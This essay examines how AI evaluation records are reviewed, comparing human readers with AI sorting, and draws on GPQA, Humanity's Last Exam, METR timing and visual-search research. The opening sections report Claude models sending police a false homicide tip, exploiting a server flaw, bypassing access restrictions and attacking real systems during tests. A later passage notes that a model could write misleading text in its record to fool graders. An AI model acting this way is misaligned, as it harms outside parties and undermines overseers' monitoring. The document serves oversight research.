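On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic was testing the model by having it invent small tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model wrote that it had seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page described no suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying anything or entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

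The tip seems to have done no damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website's records show it marked as spam and that it never reached the police. But CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. That was 81 days after the tip, and the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic may have spent some of that time investigating, so we can't tell from the delay how long the record went unread.

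Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after that call, reports that Claude models also ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on what they could fetch. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact. It has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

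A test score wouldn't reveal any of this. A person or program has to read the records of what the model did. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of them before announcing a more serious set of incidents in July, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search that found four cases of models reaching the open internet. At three minutes a record and $50 an hour, having people read all 481 million would have taken 24 million hours and cost $1.2 billion.

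### What is left for people to do

Software therefore does most of the reading. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that monitors running tests for attempts to escape the test environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other programs search the records of past evaluations.

The person who gets the alert still has to work out what happened. In the July incidents, the models treated their targets as practice targets because their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. To judge how much the false description mattered, Anthropic edited a record to make it clearer that the setting wasn't a simulation. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. A program can run that comparison, but someone has to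 think of it and interpret the result.

People also grade answers that have no single correct wording, check that a test's official answers are right, and do the tasks themselves so their results can be compared with the AI's. This work is slow, and carelessness is hard to spot. Three well-known projects paid for parts of it in different ways.

### Questions that experts can answer and outsiders can't

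In 2023, David Rein and colleagues published GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They hired people with advanced training in each subject to write the questions. Writers earned bonuses when other experts in the subject answered correctly and when skilled people from other fields answered wrongly.

These two bonuses discourage different kinds of bad question. An easy question loses the writer money because outsiders get it right. A question with a wrong official answer loses money too, because experts are unlikely to choose that answer.

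The outsiders had to make a real attempt, or their failures would have shown nothing. They earned a bonus for each right answer and could use the web freely. On average they spent more than half an hour per question and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The experts got 65% right, which is low for questions in their own subject, but the figure rises to 74% after leaving out clear mistakes that some of them recognised afterwards.

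### A $500,000 prize for questions that AI gets wrong

The organisers of another test put more of their money into writing questions. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a $500,000 prize pool, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, and the finished test has 2,500 public questions.

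Several leading AI models tried to answer each question before a reviewer saw it. Writers could submit a short-answer question only if every model failed, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one succeeded. Reviewers with graduate degrees then read the questions, but they didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

Selecting questions that models fail also selects questions with wrong official answers, because a model that answers one of those correctly appears to have failed. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 produced questions that the models failed. If 5% of the attempts had wrong official answers and all of those got through, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000 questions reaching reviewers, or 27%. A five-minute check wouldn't catch many of them.

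Checking the questions properly would have been expensive but affordable. Paying experts $100 an hour to spend an hour on each of the 2,500 final questions would have cost $250,000, half the prize pool.

Instead, much of the checking came later. The organisers invited the public to report errors after release, and recruited students to solve a sample of questions in full. Several groups of experts have also audited the answers:

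| Who checked | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| The organisers | A sample of 200 questions | Experts disputed an estimated 15.4% |
| The organisers | Biology, chemistry and health questions | Experts disputed about 18%, or 25% if one objection was enough |
| FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for research | Biology and chemistry questions | About 29% had wrong or misleading answers |
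| Researchers at Alibaba | All 2,500 questions | 668 were fine, 1,143 needed revision and 689 remained uncertain |

The FutureHouse figure comes from The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The 18% and 25% figures differ only because they use different rules for counting an objection. Phan and colleagues defend the lower figure by arguing that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter and that the others had missed. That is a good reason to use several reviewers, although authors defending their own questions also have an interest in winning the argument.

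The Alibaba result is much less bad than it looks, because *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also revised questions in which only the explanation was faulty, which doesn't affect a model's score. Models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points on items where the question or official answer changed, and by about 8 to 12 points on the whole test. These gains imply that the question or answer changed in about a quarter of the test's questions.

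These corrections broke one tie but otherwise left the order of the seven models in the results unchanged. A company choosing between models would have lost little by using the faulty test, but someone using it to judge whether AI had passed a given level of expertise would have underestimated AI's ability.

Zhai and colleagues used answers from several leading models as evidence when looking for errors, though experts made the final decisions, so some of the corrections may reflect a mistake that the models share. But the models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the questions and answers. A sponsor with a limited budget could start with the questions where several models confidently agree on an answer that differs from the official one.

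### Timing people on the same tasks as AI

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how long software tasks take people and then finds the length of task an AI system can complete. Its researchers collected 563 human attempts, which took more than 1,500 hours in total. At $50 an hour, that would cost over $75,000 before bonuses, and skilled programmers usually charge more.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses part of this collection. Professionals worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems. They could earn bonuses for completing a task and for being faster than others who attempted it. METR recorded their screens and audio to check for cheating, such as using prohibited AI tools.

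Of about 460 attempts, 286 counted as successes. METR took the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours. If the slowest person instead gives up after three hours because they can no longer earn the speed bonus, only the other two times count, and the mean falls to 1.4 hours. The task then looks shorter than it is, and an AI system that completes it looks less capable.

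| Who was paid | What earned extra money | What the payment encouraged | What it didn't reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA's question writers | Experts answering correctly and outsiders failing | Clear questions that are hard to look up | Important subjects |
| GPQA's outsiders | Right answers | A determined search | Explaining how they found the answer |
| Humanity's Last Exam's question writers | A place among the best 550 questions | Questions that AI models fail | Having someone else check the answer |
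| METR's professionals | Success, and beating other people's times | Fast, complete work | Persisting when a task goes slowly |

Only GPQA paid writers according to whether an independent expert reached the same answer. It has less than a fifth as many questions as Humanity's Last Exam, probably because several people had to attempt each question.

### How often graders agree

A second opinion helps less when the work requires judgment, because honest graders often disagree. The people OpenAI hired to compare chatbot replies for its 2022 InstructGPT models agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

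AI graders can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked experts to pick the better of two chatbot replies to open-ended questions. Leaving out ties, two people made the same choice 81% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4 made the same choice as a person 85% of the time. On HealthBench, a 2025 test that uses medical conversations, an AI grader matched physicians' judgments about as well as other physicians did.

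These AI graders are all old, and today's models are much more capable. But the figures cover only choosing the better of two replies or checking a medical reply against a list of criteria, so they don't show how well an AI grader would recognise that a model had sent a false tip to the police.

Agreement is also a poor measure of care when problems are rare. Suppose 1% of records contain a problem, and two readers each catch 70% of them and never raise a false alarm. They will agree on 99.6% of records, while two readers who cleared everything without looking would agree on 100%. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that removes the agreement expected by chance, is 0.70 out of a possible 1 for the first pair. A sponsor should ask for that figure or for the share of known problems that each reader catches.

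### Mistakes an AI grader can share

An AI grader may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, especially if both were trained on similar text. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. In one set of results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A grader relying on its own knowledge would often mark such an answer as correct. AI graders also tend to favour long replies and replies from models like themselves.

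Humanity's Last Exam gives the grader the official answer and instructs it to judge only whether the model's answer matches, not to solve the problem itself. The grader's own beliefs then matter much less, but a wrong official answer makes every score on that question wrong.

A record of AI behaviour has no official answer, so the grader depends on a description of the test, which can be false. If Anthropic had given a grader the same account of the July tests that it gave the models, the grader would have read an attack on a real company as a normal move in a practice exercise. A human reader with the same briefing could make the same mistake. To catch it, a reader needs separate evidence, such as a log of which outside computers the model contacted.

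A model might also write something in its record that persuades the grader that nothing is wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened in July, as Anthropic found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. A method that works on those records could fail on records from a model that does try to conceal evidence.

### Why people miss rare problems

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in pictures of overlapping objects, similar to X-rays of luggage.

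| Share of pictures containing a tool | Share of tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Volunteers who had looked at dozens of pictures without finding a tool became quicker to say that nothing was there, even though the tools in the last row were no harder to see.

Some of these misses were accidental key presses. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff let people correct their previous answer, and most of the effect disappeared. Wolfe's group later used harder pictures and found that people still missed many rare targets when they could correct themselves.

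The effect also appears in trained professionals. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms that showed cancer, and 50 that didn't, into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same 100 cases in a separate session, knowing that cancer was common among them, they missed 12%.

Airports deal with this by using threat image projection, which adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-rays of real bags. After the screener responds, the system reveals that the threat was false. Screeners therefore see threats far more often, and supervisors can measure how many each person catches. It is harder to know whether the system helps screeners find real bombs, since hardly any pass through. In a laboratory, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback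 reduced misses when the targets became rare again.

The same method should work for AI records. An evaluator could take real records and edit in a false tip, a stolen password or an attempt to reach a forbidden server. The edited records would be like gold questions, except that they would also make the reader expect to find something. If 1% of 10,000 ordinary records already contain a problem, adding 500 edited ones would raise the share to almost 6%.

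Reading AI records is only partly like screening luggage. A screener looks at each bag for a few seconds and knows what a gun looks like. Someone reading an AI record has to follow what the model was trying to do, and the serious problems may be ones that nobody has thought of. The instructions in the Philadelphia test, for example, didn't forbid submitting forms. Practising on planted passwords will make readers better at finding passwords but may not help them notice new kinds of problems.

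Text has advantages too. A program can search it for web addresses or commands, a reader can go back over it, and an evaluator can ask for a sentence on what the model did at each stage, which is hard to write without reading the record. The miss rates from visual search are therefore a warning rather than estimates for this work.

### Ten thousand records

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 records and 100 of them contain a problem. A reader paid $50 an hour spends three minutes on each record, which costs $2.50 per record, and catches 70% of the problems. For now, suppose that readers' mistakes are unrelated.

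An AI system can sort the records first for 5 cents each, or $500 in total. Its strict setting flags 90% of the problem records and 10% of the harmless ones, leaving 1,080 records for people to read. Its loose setting flags 98% of the problem records and 30% of the harmless ones, leaving 3,068.

| Who reads what | Cost | Problems caught | Problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person reads everything | $25,000 | 70 | 30 |
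| Two people read everything | $50,000 | 91 | 9 |
| Strict AI sorting, then one person | $3,200 | 63 | 37 |
| Strict AI sorting, then two people | $5,900 | 82 | 18 |
| Loose AI sorting, then one person | $8,170 | 69 | 31 |
| Loose AI sorting, then two people | $15,840 | 89 | 11 |

The first person to read everything finds problems at a cost of $357 each. A second person reading everything finds 21 more for $25,000, or about $1,190 each. Strict sorting with two readers catches more problems than one person reading everything, for less than a quarter of the price. Loose sorting with two readers catches nearly as many as two people reading everything, and saves $34,000.

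Sorting might also help readers catch a larger share of the problems. After strict sorting, 8% of the remaining records contain a problem, up from 1%. If readers improved as much as Wolfe's volunteers did when the share of targets rose from 1% to 10%, one person would catch 84% of those problems, or 76 in all, for $3,200. This gain would need to be tested before anyone relied on it.

False alarms add work because someone senior has to review each one. If each reader wrongly flags 2% of harmless records, one person reading everything produces 198 false alarms and two produce 392. At 20 minutes each, reviewing 392 would take 131 hours.

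The AI system's misses are difficult to measure by sampling. After strict sorting, 8,920 unflagged records remain, with ten problems among them. A person could read 500 of these at random for $1,250 and would most likely find nothing, but if that reader catches 70% of problems, the result would still be consistent with as many as 76 problems in the unflagged pile. Running the sorting program on 100 records with known problems and counting how many it flags is more informative, provided that those problems resemble the ones that matter.

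### Paying the readers

Paying for accuracy on ordinary records hardly rewards care, because someone who clears every record without reading it is right 99% of the time, and the careful reader in the example is right 99.7%. If skimming saves two and a half minutes, worth $2.08, the checking rate times the bonus must be almost $300 to meet the spot-check condition.

Planting problems makes the bonus smaller, but it is still expensive. With 500 planted problems among 10,500 records, the evaluator would have to pay about $62 for each one caught. A careful reader would catch 350 and collect almost $22,000 in bonuses, on top of $26,250 for the reading. Paying a single bonus for reaching a pass mark should cost less, as should offering more work to people who do well. The evaluator also has to deduct something for false alarms, or readers will flag everything.

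Hourly pay seems better than payment per record, because some records are much longer than others and the longest may contain the most problems. A few trained readers who stay for months can also learn what is normal for a particular model, while crowdworkers who each see 20 records have little chance to.

### When two readers make the same mistake

The figure of 91 problems caught by two readers is right only if one reader's misses are unrelated to the other's. In practice, some problems are harder to see than others. Suppose 60 of the 100 are fairly obvious and each reader catches 95% of them, while the other 40 are subtle and each reader catches only 32.5%. Each reader still catches 70, but together they catch only about 82 and miss about 18 instead of nine.

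In general, if each reader misses a share *m* of the problems and the correlation between their misses is *r*, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m*(1 − *m*)

With *m* at 30%, two readers together miss 9% of the problems if *r* is zero, 18% if *r* is about 0.45, and 30% if *r* is 1. When *r* is 1, the second reader finds no problems that the first missed, so the evaluator has wasted the $25,000 spent on the second reader.

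Shared misses can also make an evaluator underestimate how many problems remain. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. An evaluator can estimate the total number of problems the same way, using the overlap between two readers' findings. If each finds 70 problems and 49 are the same, the estimate is 70 × 70 / 49 = 100, which is correct. In the example with subtle problems, about 58 are the same, so the estimate is only 84. The evaluator would conclude that about two problems remained when there were 18.

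The way an evaluator organises the work can make this worse. Readers who see each other's verdicts, or the same AI-written summary, no longer judge independently. They may also take less care if they know that someone else will read the same record. If this lowers each reader's catch rate from 70% to 45%, two readers together catch no more problems than one careful reader would alone.

A sorting program does less harm when it misses the same problems that people miss. If all ten problems that the strict setting misses are subtle, one person reading only the flagged records catches about 67 of the original 100. A person reading every record catches 70, only slightly more, because they would miss most of those ten anyway. The greater risk is that the program makes the same mistake as the model under test and so misses a problem that people would easily notice.

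To guard against that, the evaluator could have one person read 500 randomly chosen records without seeing the program's verdicts. That person would get network logs as well as the model's own account. This check would cost $1,250 at the usual rate. It won't find many rare problems, but it could reveal a common mistake in how the program reads the records.
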